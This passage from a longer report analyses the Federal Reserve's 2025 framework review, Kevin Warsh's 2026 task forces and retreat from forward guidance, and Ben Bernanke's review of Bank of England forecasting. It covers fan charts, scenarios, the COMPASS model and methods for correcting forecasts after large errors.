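The FOMC made these changes on schedule. In 2020 it committed to a public review about every five years, and it announced the second one in November 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025). Because the review was scheduled, nobody had to admit a failure for it to begin. Ten months after the FOMC adopted the results, a new chair, Kevin Warsh, started a broader set of reviews led by outsiders, before the next scheduled one was due.

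### The second scheduled review

The 2025 review largely followed the pattern of the first. Officials held ten Fed Listens events with groups including retirees, union members and small business owners, according to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Review* (2025). In 2019 hardly anyone at these events had mentioned inflation. Powell's *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (2025) reported that participants now stressed the importance of stable prices. Academics presented research at a conference in May 2025, and Fed staff wrote ten papers, which the FOMC discussed between January and June.

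One of the papers examined why the Fed's forecasters had underestimated how high inflation would go and how long it would last. According to Leduc and colleagues, the staff thought forecasts might improve if forecasters watched the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people and used models in which inflation can speed up suddenly. The staff also cautioned that methods that would have predicted pandemic inflation might work less well in ordinary times. They could not tell which lessons were general because they had only one such episode to study.

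Another paper compared inflation averaging with ordinary inflation targeting, this time in models that included supply shocks. Averaging still did better when interest rates were stuck at their lower bound, but the advantage largely disappeared if a central bank with an ordinary target used well-designed forward guidance. The FOMC could therefore lose little by dropping averaging, provided it kept forward guidance available for the next deep recession.

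The Fed excluded its 2 percent inflation goal from the review, as it had in 2019. Inflation was below the goal in 2019 and above it in 2025. Brookings notes that even economists who favour a higher goal thought it unwise to raise it in 2025. If both low and high inflation are reasons to wait, the Fed may never find a good time to review the goal. Kohn suggested that the Fed could at least explain why it had settled on 2 percent.

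The review also paid little attention to the Fed's tools. Leduc and colleagues explain that adding new ones had not been a recent concern. But the Fed also gave no new account of what it had learnt from using two existing tools, forward guidance and bond purchases, during the pandemic. This was a serious gap, because Eggertsson and Kohn had argued that the guidance of September 2020 made the delay in raising rates worse.

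### The 2020 and 2025 statements compared

The FOMC unanimously approved its new statement in August 2025. The table summarises the main changes, using a comparison by Brookings and the Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025).

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective lower bound | Interest rates will probably reach it more often than in the past, which increases the risks of low employment and low inflation | The strategy should suit "a broad range of economic conditions", and the lower bound is one possible difficulty |
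| Past misses on inflation | Seek an average of 2 percent, with inflation moderately above 2 percent after a long period below it | Seek 2 percent without making up for past misses, and "act forcefully" to keep long-term expectations there |
| Employment | Respond to "shortfalls" from a maximum that is "broad-based and inclusive" | Seek the highest level that can last while prices are stable, and accept that employment may sometimes exceed estimates of it without causing inflation |
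| Conflict between the goals | Weigh employment shortfalls against inflation deviations | Take a "balanced approach", weighing how far each goal is from being met |

Powell said that the emphasis on the lower bound had tied the 2020 statement to an overly specific set of conditions and might have complicated the Fed's communications about high inflation. On employment, he said that people had misunderstood "shortfalls", which the FOMC had never meant as a commitment to wait for inflation before raising rates. He still believed that the Fed need not raise rates just because employment was above an uncertain estimate of its maximum. In the new statement, the FOMC compromised by dropping "shortfalls" without bringing back "deviations", the word it had used before 2020.

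The 2025 statement might not have led to an earlier rate rise in 2021. It would have let the FOMC weigh high inflation against high unemployment, instead of waiting for employment to recover fully. But under the statement, members are also supposed to consider how soon they expect each problem to end. In September 2021 they expected inflation to fall almost to 2 percent within about a year, so they could have used the statement to justify waiting too.

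### Did the Fed correct itself?

Brookings concluded that the Fed had listened to its critics, and the revised text supports this. The FOMC defined maximum employment in a way consistent with stable prices, as Kohn had asked, and dropped both inflation averaging and the shortfalls language, as English and Sack had advised.

Employ America (2025) had wanted the Fed to keep the shortfalls language but called the replacement reasonable, because it preserved the idea that estimates of maximum employment are too uncertain to justify raising rates on their own. The group thought abandoning makeup strategies altogether was an overreaction to one unusual episode. Its main objection was that the FOMC had added nothing about supply shocks, even though new tariffs were already raising prices.

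This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The "balanced approach" applies when a supply shock raises both inflation and unemployment, but it gives the public little idea how long the Fed will tolerate the inflation. By June 2026 the typical FOMC member expected inflation of 3.6 percent for the year, and the committee attributed part of the inflation to supply shocks, including in energy.

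The Fed never said plainly whether the 2020 framework had contributed to its late response. Leduc and colleagues wrote that the framework had not prevented a forceful response, but the framework's critics were asking whether it had caused a late one. Powell came closer to addressing this when he acknowledged some confusion, but he was describing how other people had understood the FOMC, whereas Romer and Romer had examined the FOMC's own reasons for waiting. In 2020 he had also said that the change to "shortfalls" reflected a view that a strong job market need not cause an outbreak of inflation. In its review, the Fed could have said how well that belief about the economy had held up.

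Such caution is understandable, because a committee can agree on new wording more easily if members don't also have to agree on who was wrong, and because nearly every forecaster had expected inflation to fade. But the remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the old wording only confused people, clearer wording is enough. If it encouraged members to wait, the Fed also needs rules for making and abandoning promises about future interest rates. The 2025 statement contains no such rules.

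### Warsh withdraws from forward guidance

Warsh, a former Fed governor who wrote a report for the Bank of England in 2014, became chair in May 2026, when inflation had been above 2 percent for more than five years. At his first meeting in June, the FOMC removed forward guidance from its policy statement. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), some members thought forward guidance was unsuitable at the time, while others opposed it in general.

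Warsh also declined to submit a projection. Every quarter the 19 members of the FOMC, including those without a vote that year, forecast growth, unemployment and inflation, and give the interest rate each considers appropriate. The Fed publishes the medians and ranges, along with a "dot plot" that shows each member's interest-rate projections as anonymous dots. In June only 18 members took part, according to The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). Warsh encouraged his colleagues to continue but said that a dot did not help him make policy.

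Warsh argues that guidance makes market prices less informative to the Fed. Suppose bond investors see signs of rising inflation, but the Fed has said it will keep its rate low for two years. Bond prices will then partly reflect the Fed's promise. If Fed officials conclude from those prices that investors aren't worried, they are mistaking the effect of their own promise for investors' views on inflation. Warsh wants investors to concentrate on economic data so that the Fed can learn from market prices.

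This is a real problem, but saying less only partly solves it. A bond's value depends on future interest rates, so investors have to guess what the Fed will do whether or not it gives guidance. If it gives less, they may put more effort into guessing, and market prices will reflect those guesses as well as the economic data.

The experience of 2020–22 supports Warsh's view of guidance more than his view of projections. The September 2020 guidance was a promise that discouraged the FOMC from changing course. A projection does not commit anyone, and Warsh said that his colleagues had submitted theirs in pencil, with big erasers. Nine of the June projections showed a rate increase by the end of 2026, and the FOMC raised its rate in September.

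Giving up forward guidance permanently would also weaken the case for the 2025 statement, because the staff's comparison assumed that guidance would replace average inflation targeting when interest rates are at the lower bound. Without either, the Fed would have fewer ways to support the economy in a deep recession.

### The five task forces

At the same press conference, Warsh announced five task forces to reconsider how the Fed works. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named three outside leaders for each.

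| Task force | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Communications | Peter Fisher, University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, former head of Brazil's central bank; Mervyn King, former governor of the Bank of England |
| Balance sheet | Karen Dynan, Harvard; Raghuram Rajan, University of Chicago and former governor of India's central bank; Jeremy Stein, Harvard and former Fed governor |
| Data | Raj Chetty, Harvard; Doug McMillon, former chief executive of Walmart; Kevin Murphy, University of Chicago |
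| Productivity and jobs | Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, Stanford, on leave at Anthropic; Asha Sharma, Microsoft |
| Inflation frameworks | Greg Mankiw, Harvard; Thomas Sargent, New York University; William White, former adviser at the Bank for International Settlements |

Outsiders lead the task forces, with expertise and support from Fed staff. The task forces report to the FOMC, which makes the final decisions. Several of the outsiders know central banking well, including Rajan, who warned about financial innovation in 2005. Warsh said a good task force should include people who disagree, and that those who receive its advice should feel they have a stake in it.

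The productivity and jobs group is the least independent of the subject it assesses. It has to judge how new technologies, including AI, will affect the economy, and all three of its leaders work for companies that develop AI or invest in it. They may know things that other economists don't, but they also have an interest in high estimates of what AI can do. Such estimates could affect interest rates. When productivity grows quickly, firms can pay higher wages without raising prices as much, so a central bank that expects fast productivity growth may tolerate faster economic growth without raising interest rates.

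The Productivity and Jobs Task Force held a public conference on 16 November 2026, which the Fed livestreamed. The agenda on the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists 13 speakers from outside the Fed, including eight from companies and other employers and none from a trade union. Warsh moderated three of the four discussions. Brown (2026) reported in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that technology executives described large productivity gains and that Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic effect. The Associated Press reported in *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) that Warsh said AI could bring faster growth but avoided discussing the risk that it might raise inflation.

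Warsh had hoped that most of the task forces would finish by the end of 2026. In late October he said the balance sheet group's recommendations would probably reach the FOMC early in 2027. This group is studying the Fed's holdings of bonds and other assets, now about $6.8 trillion, which Warsh has long considered too large. Little was publicly known about its work, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). By early December none of the five groups appeared to have published findings, so outsiders could judge their membership and objectives but not their analysis.

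### A fixed schedule or a new chair

Powell led the Fed when it adopted the 2020 framework, when it responded late to inflation and when it reviewed the framework in 2025. Many of his colleagues had also taken part in those decisions. This may help explain why the FOMC was more willing to change its wording than to say what had gone wrong. Warsh had no part in them, so he could criticise them more freely.

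But Warsh had criticised the Fed's bond purchases and published projections for years, and he chose who would lead the reviews of both. Before the communications task force had started work, he had already declined to submit a projection. Fifteen prominent outsiders are unlikely to write whatever he wants, but they may find it harder to tell him that his first changes were mistaken than to criticise Powell's.

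Publication rules like those of the IMF's evaluation office could protect the task forces. The Fed said in July that the task forces would operate independently and give candid feedback. It did not promise to publish their reports in full, and it did not require the FOMC to explain which recommendations it rejected.

Scheduled reviews are better for continuity. Staff can prepare over several years, and a chair cannot easily skip a review for fear of embarrassing results. The public also knows roughly when the strategy might change, which matters because a framework works partly by shaping expectations. The task force on inflation frameworks began work less than a year after the FOMC adopted a new statement. If each new chair does the same, households and investors will have less reason to expect any framework to last.

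Scheduled reviews can delay the response to problems that arise between them. By late 2022 Powell had said he probably wouldn't repeat the guidance of September 2020, but the framework stayed in place until August 2025. The FOMC could have amended it in any January, but a coming review gives a committee a convenient reason to put off an awkward discussion. A new chair can act faster and can look at subjects that earlier reviews neglected. For example, the 2025 review was meant to cover communications, but the FOMC put off decisions on its projections, and the question passed to Warsh's task force.

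Both kinds of review have some claim to legitimacy. The president nominates the chair and the Senate confirms the choice, so a review started by a new chair has a connection to voters that one held on a staff timetable lacks. But that connection may also lead people to suspect the chair of reviewing the Fed on the president's behalf. The scheduled reviews did more to hear from the public, and the Fed published the staff papers behind them. The task forces have so far relied much more on academics, executives and former officials.

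The Fed may end up with a mixture of the two. In October Warsh announced that one of the eight FOMC meetings in 2027 would deal only with strategy, with no vote on interest rates, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). This would give members regular time to question the framework between the larger reviews, the next of which is due around 2030.

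### What later reviewers would lose

The communications task force may recommend changes to the projections, and Warsh has said its review will also cover minutes and transcripts. Reviewers used these records to judge the Fed's response to inflation in 2021. People outside the Fed needed the September 2021 projections to show clearly that its policy was hard to justify even on its own forecasts, and Romer and Romer needed the minutes to trace the FOMC's reasons for waiting.

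Losing one projection out of 19 hardly affects the median. But the chair leads the discussion and speaks for the committee, so the chair's forecast is the one a later reviewer would most want to see. Suppose the median member expects inflation to stay at 3 percent, and Warsh persuades the committee to cut rates because he expects inflation to fall. If it does fall, a speech about his general outlook won't show whether he forecast the size and timing of the change or was just lucky.

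The present projections are a flawed record. Each member assumes the interest rate that he or she considers right, so the medians may not describe anybody's view. For example:

| Member | Interest rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3.5% |
| B | 4% | 2.5% |
| C | 5% | 3.0% |
| Median | 4% | 3.0% |

No member here expects 3 percent inflation with a 4 percent interest rate, so a reviewer who tests the medians as one forecast is testing a combination no member expected. The Fed could fix this by publishing each member's forecasts together, so readers can see which interest rate goes with which inflation forecast. That would mean publishing more detail, while Warsh's own practice points towards publishing less.

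Staff forecasts would fill part of the gap, but the Fed releases them only after about five years, and they show the staff's expectations rather than the decision-makers'. Reviewers also need to know which alternatives the committee considered, because Svensson's *ex ante* test compares the chosen policy with other options. Warsh said that in June 2026 the FOMC had discussed only one proposal instead of the usual range. He thought this had deepened the discussion, and he left open whether it would happen again. If it becomes normal, later reviewers will have less evidence of what else the committee could have done.

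The Fed could meet Warsh's objection and still keep a record of its forecasts if members, including the chair, wrote down their forecasts at each meeting and released them two years later. Investors would then have no new dots to treat as guidance, and reviewers would still know what each member had expected. But the public could no longer use the forecasts to challenge a decision while the FOMC still had time to change it.

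## The Bernanke review of forecasting at the Bank of England

The Bank of England publishes a single forecast, which its whole Monetary Policy Committee approves, so by 2022 anyone could see that the committee had badly misjudged inflation. In November 2021 it forecast inflation of 3.4 percent for the end of 2022, according to the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022.

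The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which questions the Bank about its decisions, asked for an independent review, as the committee's chair recalled in its *Oral evidence* (2024). The Bank's board of directors, the Court, commissioned one in May 2023 and announced in July that Bernanke would lead it. He published his report in April 2024.

The Court asked Bernanke how the Bank should make and use forecasts "in times of high uncertainty from big shocks and structural change". This covered the staff's work, the analysis of supply shocks, the conditioning assumptions, the forecast's role in decisions, and how the Bank explains risks to the public. The Court also specified that the review should look forward rather than assess past policy decisions. This ruled out from the start the question of whether the MPC had raised interest rates too late, which many people wanted answered.

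### How Bernanke worked

Bernanke and his team held about 60 interviews with every current MPC member, some former members, Bank staff, journalists, investors, academics, trade union economists and rival forecasters. He spent three weeks inside the Bank before the interest-rate decision of November 2023, watching staff build the forecast and argue about it with the committee. With special permission, he also sat in on the meetings where the MPC made its decision. The Bank's evaluation office led case studies of recent forecasts, surveyed staff and helped him compare the Bank with six other central banks.

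Bernanke relied on Bank employees for much of his evidence, though he told the Treasury Committee that they had given him whatever he asked for. He did not ask for transcripts of recent Monetary Policy Committee meetings, which the Bank releases after eight years. Watching one round of meetings could teach him how the process worked, but it was a poor way to learn what had gone wrong in 2021, because by late 2023 the members had been through the inflation and knew that a former head of the Federal Reserve was in the room.

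### Was the Bank worse than its peers?

Bernanke compared forecasts of inflation one year ahead. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), the size of a typical miss, in percentage points. The last row is for the Consensus Economics average of private forecasts for Britain.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 Q1–2021 Q1 | 2021 Q2–2023 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
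| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Private forecasters, for Britain | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

The sixth peer, the Federal Reserve, is missing because it publishes forecasts on a different timetable, leaving only one comparable figure a year. Bernanke concluded there was little basis for singling out the Bank for criticism.

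The figures support that conclusion, but they don't measure the banks' relative skill. Gas prices in Britain rose by 520 percent between the start of 2021 and August 2022, while the rise in gas prices did much less harm in the United States. Suppose one bank misses by 4.6 points, of which an unforeseeable energy shock explains 4.0, and another misses by 3.1 points, of which energy explains 1.0. The second bank has the smaller error, but 2.1 points of it remain unexplained, compared with 0.6 points for the first. The comparison is also limited because the worst period covers only ten quarters and the forecasts overlap.

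Private forecasters are a fairer comparison for the Bank than other central banks, because they were predicting the same economy. In the first year of the pandemic, the Bank's growth forecasts had a root mean square error of 12.95, almost the same as the 12.85 for private forecasts of British growth. The four other central banks with comparable figures had errors between 4.44 and 7.23.

The Bank's inflation forecast errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of private forecasters, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. After a large shared shock, such similar errors could mean that nobody could have foreseen it or that everyone made the same mistake. Bernanke allowed for a shared mistake, writing that any faults of method or analysis belonged to central banking in general. He told the Treasury Committee that central banks had all been wrong to expect firms to repair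 their supply chains quickly, but that this need not have been groupthink, since they were looking at similar evidence.

To settle the matter, a reviewer would have to break the errors down by cause, or find a forecaster who started from different assumptions and did better, because comparing the sizes of errors is not enough. One shared assumption was that households and firms would go on expecting low inflation whatever happened to prices. Goodhart and a co-author studied forecasts made two years ahead and attributed some of the errors to an unwarranted belief of this kind.

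### Old software and a neglected model

The most serious problems Bernanke found were in the Bank's tools. Staff had a database of several million data series, but its software was so out of date that finding one series or drawing a chart could require extra programs and several steps. They often had to copy the results of one model into another by hand. Each quarterly forecast took about six weeks, which left them little time to repair the system.

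COMPASS, the Bank's main model, had lost most of its importance. It had no detailed account of banks or energy, and it tended to predict that the economy would return to normal too quickly. It also assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations stay at 2 percent, so any burst of inflation in the model eventually dies out. Staff no longer used it to estimate the effects of interest rates, a basic part of any central bank's forecast. They mainly used it to combine the results of other models and people's judgements consistently.

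The review also found problems with staffing. Staff who answered a survey had spent an average of about three years in their current role, and many believed that the way to get promoted was to move to another job. Staff with doctorates were the best trained to rebuild the models, but in areas that contribute to the forecast, 45 percent of them spent a substantial or moderate amount of time on it, compared with 73 percent of staff without doctorates.

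Bernanke told the Treasury Committee that he did not know exactly how some of the problems with the Bank's neglected forecasting tools had arisen, but thought the Bank had been too busy with immediate crises. That can be only part of the answer. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from economists, journalists and former policymakers. One respondent, Kate Barker, was surprised to read about problems that had existed when she left the MPC in 2010. Aikman, a former Bank economist, observed that outsiders examined the Bank's forecasts closely but hardly ever examined the tools used to produce them. He suggested that the Treasury Committee appoint a panel of experts to inspect those tools regularly.

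### Small steps and accumulated judgement

Staff began each forecast with the previous one and adjusted it for new data. The MPC's judgements carried over too, so new adjustments went on top of old ones. Bernanke called this incrementalism and thought it could make the Bank slower to notice that the economy had changed.

MPC members came to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the Bank's models implied, and they raised the forecasts by hand. To see the problem with this, suppose a model keeps predicting wage growth of 3 percent when wages are growing by 5 percent, and the committee adds another half a point to the forecast each quarter. After a year the forecast is right, but the model still has its fault, and nobody has had to work out what the fault was.

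Bernanke wanted staff to report large errors that the conditioning assumptions could not explain, and to meet the MPC regularly to discuss whether a model or judgement needed to change. He also thought this would test for groupthink. Groupthink was probably not to blame if most errors came from unpredictable events such as a jump in energy prices, but it might be if the Bank kept failing to correct its own models. The test is useful, but it can miss groupthink about the assumptions themselves. A committee whose members all accept the same path for energy prices without preparing for a worse one may also be suffering from groupthink, yet the resulting error would count as bad luck.

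### Forecasts the committee did not believe

Some of the Bank's most embarrassing forecasts followed from its rules about what to assume. Bernanke gave three examples.

In February 2021 the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whom employers had sent home, was due to end. Almost everyone expected the government to extend it. But the Bank included only announced policies in its forecast, so it predicted a rise in unemployment. The government extended the scheme shortly afterwards, and the rise never came.

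In August 2022 the same rule made the Bank assume that the government would do nothing more about soaring energy bills, and the Bank forecast very high inflation and a long recession. Coroneo puts the inflation forecast for the last quarter of that year at 13.1 percent, while actual inflation was 10.8 percent.

In November 2022 the Bank took its interest-rate path from financial markets, where investors expected higher rates than the MPC probably did. This produced another forecast of a long recession. The Governor told reporters that the committee's view of the right rate was closer to the current rate than the market path was, but headlines about a recession drew more attention than his remark.

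These cases differ from the large forecast errors of 2021 because members had good reason to doubt the assumptions when they published the forecasts. Assumptions about energy prices and interest rates also contributed to the 2021 errors, but Bernanke could not tell whether policymakers had disagreed with them at the time. Better warnings about assumptions would have spared the Bank some embarrassment in 2022, but would have done little about a mistake that the committee shared.

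### The twelve recommendations

| Purpose | Recommendations | What Bernanke proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the tools | 1–4 | Modernise the data software, give staff time to maintain models, replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS, and model expectations, wages, banks, energy and supply more realistically |
| Support decisions | 5–7 | Investigate errors and old judgements, reward expertise, and give the MPC alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast |
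| Explain decisions | 8–11 | Publish some of the scenarios, give the central forecast less prominence, shorten the policy statement, and drop fan charts |
| Put things in order | 12 | Repair the tools first, and change policymaking and communication cautiously |

The last recommendation matters because staff need the tools to produce scenarios. If they can barely produce one forecast on time, they cannot produce four. The Bank would have to spend more money, at least for a while, before the public saw much difference.

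### Fan charts or scenarios?

Since the 1990s the Bank had published its forecasts as fan charts. A dark band in the middle shows the most likely path, and paler bands on either side spread out over the forecast period. The Bank expected the outcome to fall inside the fan 90 percent of the time. Staff based the fan's width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The MPC could then widen or narrow the fan, or make it lopsided if members thought inflation was more likely to be above than below the central forecast.

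Bernanke thought the fan charts gave a false impression of precision, because MPC members had little or no quantitative basis for their adjustments. They also adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a shock to one usually affects the others. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed said the charts did little to help people understand the forecast. Barker's experience supports his first point. The MPC widened the fans during the 2008 financial crisis, but while she was a member it never seemed the right time to say that uncertainty had fallen.

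Bernanke preferred scenarios. For example, the central forecast might show inflation back at 2 percent in two years. In a scenario where wages respond more strongly to prices, the same interest rate would leave inflation at 4 percent, and bringing it down would take a rate one percentage point higher. If the MPC publishes both, the public can see why it is raising the rate by more than the central forecast seems to require. The MPC can also use scenarios to compare different interest-rate paths, which it cannot do with a single forecast.

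Several respondents in Aikman and Barwell were reluctant to give up the fan charts. Barwell, another former Bank economist, objected that policy should depend on the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes, not on the most likely one. If members see a 70 percent chance of 2 percent inflation and a 30 percent chance of 5 percent, the most likely outcome is 2 percent but the average is 2.9 percent. Under Bernanke's proposals, the MPC would say that the risks were on the high side without giving a number, so a reader could not tell whether the average it had in mind was 2.1 or 2.9 percent.

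Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics thought that choosing a few scenarios from the huge number available would be even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Aikman pointed out that scenarios are also harder for later reviewers to score. About 36 of 40 outcomes should fall inside a 90 percent fan, so if only 28 do, the Bank has been overconfident. But if the Bank publishes a scenario in which energy prices double, and they rise by only 50 percent, reviewers can't score it unless someone runs the model again.

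Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its past errors and an analysis of the recent ones, which would partly answer this objection. Readers could then see the usual size of the Bank's errors, but not how uncertain it was about its current forecast. European Central Bank staff offer a compromise by drawing symmetrical fan charts from past errors. This gives outsiders a range they can test, without the adjustments that Bernanke found hardest to defend.

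### Did he go far enough on the models?

The econometrician David Hendry and the economist John Muellbauer, both at Oxford, welcomed most of the recommendations but were astonished that the Bank needed such basic advice. In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, they argue that Bernanke missed a deeper fault in COMPASS and similar models, which pull every forecast back towards an old normal. A very simple model of this type is:

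next quarter's inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (this quarter's inflation − 2)

If inflation settles at 6 percent, a model built on 2 percent as the normal rate predicts 4 percent for the next quarter, which is 2 points too low. It repeats that error every quarter until somebody changes the normal rate, even if it is given more data. Hendry and Muellbauer want models that adapt after such a shift. They cite the Office for Budget Responsibility, which for a decade predicted a recovery in British productivity that did not happen. A more adaptable version of that kind of model reduced the root mean square error by 75 percent.

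They also complain that the Bank dismissed a challenge to test its model on data from the 1970s, another period of war, energy shortage and inflation. Bernanke told the Treasury Committee that leaving those years out was defensible because the economy had changed, though policymakers should know the lessons of the period. He was talking about the data used to estimate a model, and his argument is sound for that purpose, but it is a weaker reason not to test a model on those years. A model built on recent data may fail on the 1970s for good reasons, but staff would still learn how it behaves in an energy crisis.

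The international comparison gives little support to Hendry and Muellbauer's criticism of COMPASS. COMPASS is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a type that builds up the economy from the choices of individual households and firms. Hendry and Muellbauer consider such models mathematically unsound when the economy shifts. The central banks of Norway and New Zealand also use them as their main models, and both forecast inflation better than the Bank did in 2021–23. They faced different shocks, so this doesn't prove the models sound, but it makes it hard to blame the Bank's errors on its choice of model.

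*Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) tested statistical models that use very little economic theory and predict inflation from the prices of individual goods and services. They all missed the rise in inflation that began in mid-2021, too. The Bank's published forecasts were much more accurate than the models' up to three months ahead, but several of the models matched or beat the Bank at four to six months.

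DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the MPC, was more pessimistic in Aikman and Barwell. She doubted that a better model would make the Bank much more accurate, because other central banks had also missed the inflation, and some of them presumably had newer or different models. She may be right about the first surprise in a crisis, but a model that adapts faster could still reduce the errors that follow.

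### Correcting a forecast after repeated errors

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, propose a way to adapt forecasts within a month or two. When errors keep growing in the same direction, they treat the pattern as evidence about what has changed. In an invented example, a price index stands at 100 and has been rising by 0.2 points a month, or about 2.4 percent a year. The monthly rise then unexpectedly jumps to 0.7 points.

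| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the old trend | 100.2 | 100.4 | 100.6 |
| Outcome | 100.7 | 101.4 | 102.1 |
| Error | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

1. The forecaster extends the old trend to month 1 and is 0.5 points too low.
2. This may have been a freak month. The forecaster adds a one-off correction, which cancels the error for month 1 but leaves the trend alone. The forecast for month 2 is still 100.4.
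3. Month 2 brings an error of +1.0. After a freak month, the error would have disappeared. After a single jump in the price level, it would have stayed at +0.5. An error that has grown in the same direction suggests that the trend itself has changed.
4. The forecaster adds a new trend that starts in month 1, and tests whether it makes the one-off corrections unnecessary. An extra 0.5 points a month explains both errors, so the new trend replaces them.
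5. The forecast for month 3 is now 100.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 102.1, which is correct. The forecaster keeps this trend until large errors appear again.

Over a full year, the old trend implies inflation of about 2.4 percent and the corrected one about 8.4 percent.

A surge in prices may also fade. The forecaster therefore tries a second kind of trend, in which the extra rise after k months is:

extra rise = ψ × log(k + 1)

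The first error, 0.5, equals ψ × log 2, so ψ is about 0.72. The extra rise is then 0.5 points after one month, 0.8 after two and 1.0 after three, so each month adds less than the last. The forecaster keeps whichever trend fits the errors better.

Castle and colleagues first tried the method on 10,000 artificial series. When the change in trend was at least four times as large as the usual monthly noise, the method detected it from a single new observation more than 90 percent of the time. A change half that size took two observations. They then applied the method to British consumer prices up to March 2024, using only the data available at each point. The series contained four shocks, and the method made only seven large errors. One set of its forecasts ran for 16 months, through the peak of inflation and the slowdown that followed. A companion paper, *Could the Bank of England have avoided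 mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026), reports substantial gains over the Bank's projections.

The result is impressive, but the authors already knew that inflation had surged when they designed the method. A bank that had adopted it in 2015 would also have had to deal with its false alarms. They warn that correcting the trend after just one error can make forecasts worse if the cause was an unusual month or a single jump. They can also update the method every month, which gives it an advantage over the Bank's quarterly forecast.

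It also could not have prevented the inflation, because it reacts to a surge that has already begun and interest rates work slowly. But it could have shown the MPC by late 2021 that its forecasts were failing systematically. The usual test for bias would not have shown this, because it averages a bad run with many calmer years. That is why Kanngiesser and Willems found the Bank's inflation forecasts unbiased over a record going back to 2011.

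Castle said in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* that the Bank could usefully add the approach to its existing models. The approach would fit well with Bernanke's advice. He feared that adjustments like the one-off correction in step 2 could hide a fault in a model, but this correction lasts only until the forecaster has enough evidence to change the model.

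### The questions left out

Jagjit Chadha, then director of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, feared that the MPC would get too little blame if attention went to its models. In his contribution to Aikman and Barwell, he pointed out that the Bank had forecast strong growth in demand in early 2021, yet kept its interest rate at a record low until December and continued to buy bonds. He thought the MPC already had the tools it needed and had used them badly. Another economist told the editors that the inflation had resulted from judgements about the economy and bond purchases, and that these judgements would have been the same however the Bank had presented its forecasts.

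When the Treasury Committee asked whether the MPC could have done better with what it knew, Bernanke replied that this was outside his remit and that he had no useful information to offer. His report does show that the Bank began raising rates after New Zealand and Norway but before Canada, Sweden, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. He warned readers not to treat this as a verdict. The order doesn't establish whether the Bank moved in time, because these central banks could all have been late.

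Chadha's evidence does not settle the question either, since fast growth after a collapse in output need not justify higher interest rates. Svensson's *ex ante* test would require the inflation forecasts that the MPC had in 2021 for several possible interest-rate paths. Bernanke found the Bank poorly equipped to produce such scenarios, which also makes it harder to judge the decisions that he could not examine.

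Critics also regretted that he made no formal recommendation on publishing the interest rates the MPC itself expects. He thought publishing them would make policy clearer but called the change highly consequential and left it for later. Jumana Saleheen, an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, wanted every member to publish forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates as part of their accountability to Parliament. Barwell wanted members' names attached, unlike the anonymous dots at the Federal Reserve. Adrian Pagan, an Australian economist, warned that people treat a central bank's expected path as a promise and make decisions based on it.

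Julius and Chadha wanted instead to hand the forecast to the staff and let the MPC use it as it chose. Members would spend less time negotiating over details and have less reason to defend a forecast that was not theirs. Bernanke disagreed, telling the Treasury Committee that members learned from helping to build the forecast and seemed to improve it. But it made him uneasy to hear people at the Bank call the forecast a "joint product" with the policy decision, because this suggested that members sometimes chose a policy and then shaped a forecast to explain it.

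A staff forecast alongside named forecasts from the committee members would be most useful to a later reviewer, who could then separate the staff's mistakes from the committee's. The Bank already names the members who vote against a decision, but without their forecasts a reviewer has no figures to show whether a dissenter expected more inflation than the others or was less willing to tolerate it.

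## What the Bank of England changed, and its 2026 report on its own errors

The Bank of England has moved part of the way towards that arrangement. Since 2025 its minutes have included each MPC member's explanation of their vote, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). Staff now propose the central forecast, and the committee no longer has to adopt it as its best view, but members still don't publish their own forecasts.

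### From best judgement to reasonable baseline

The published forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement". By January 2026, the Bank of England was describing it as a projection that a majority of members agree is a reasonable baseline. Five of the nine members can therefore approve a forecast even if none of them thinks it is the most likely outcome. This suits a divided committee, but it also means no member has to answer for the forecast if it turns out to be wrong.

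In *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank, called the move away from a single forecast "quite a philosophical change". She argued that the old approach risked making policymakers look more certain than they were.

Most of Bernanke's visible recommendations are now in place. The Bank regularly publishes scenarios, has streamlined its policy statement and no longer draws fan charts. Staff give the MPC alternative paths for the interest rate and have published a first report on the Bank's forecast errors.

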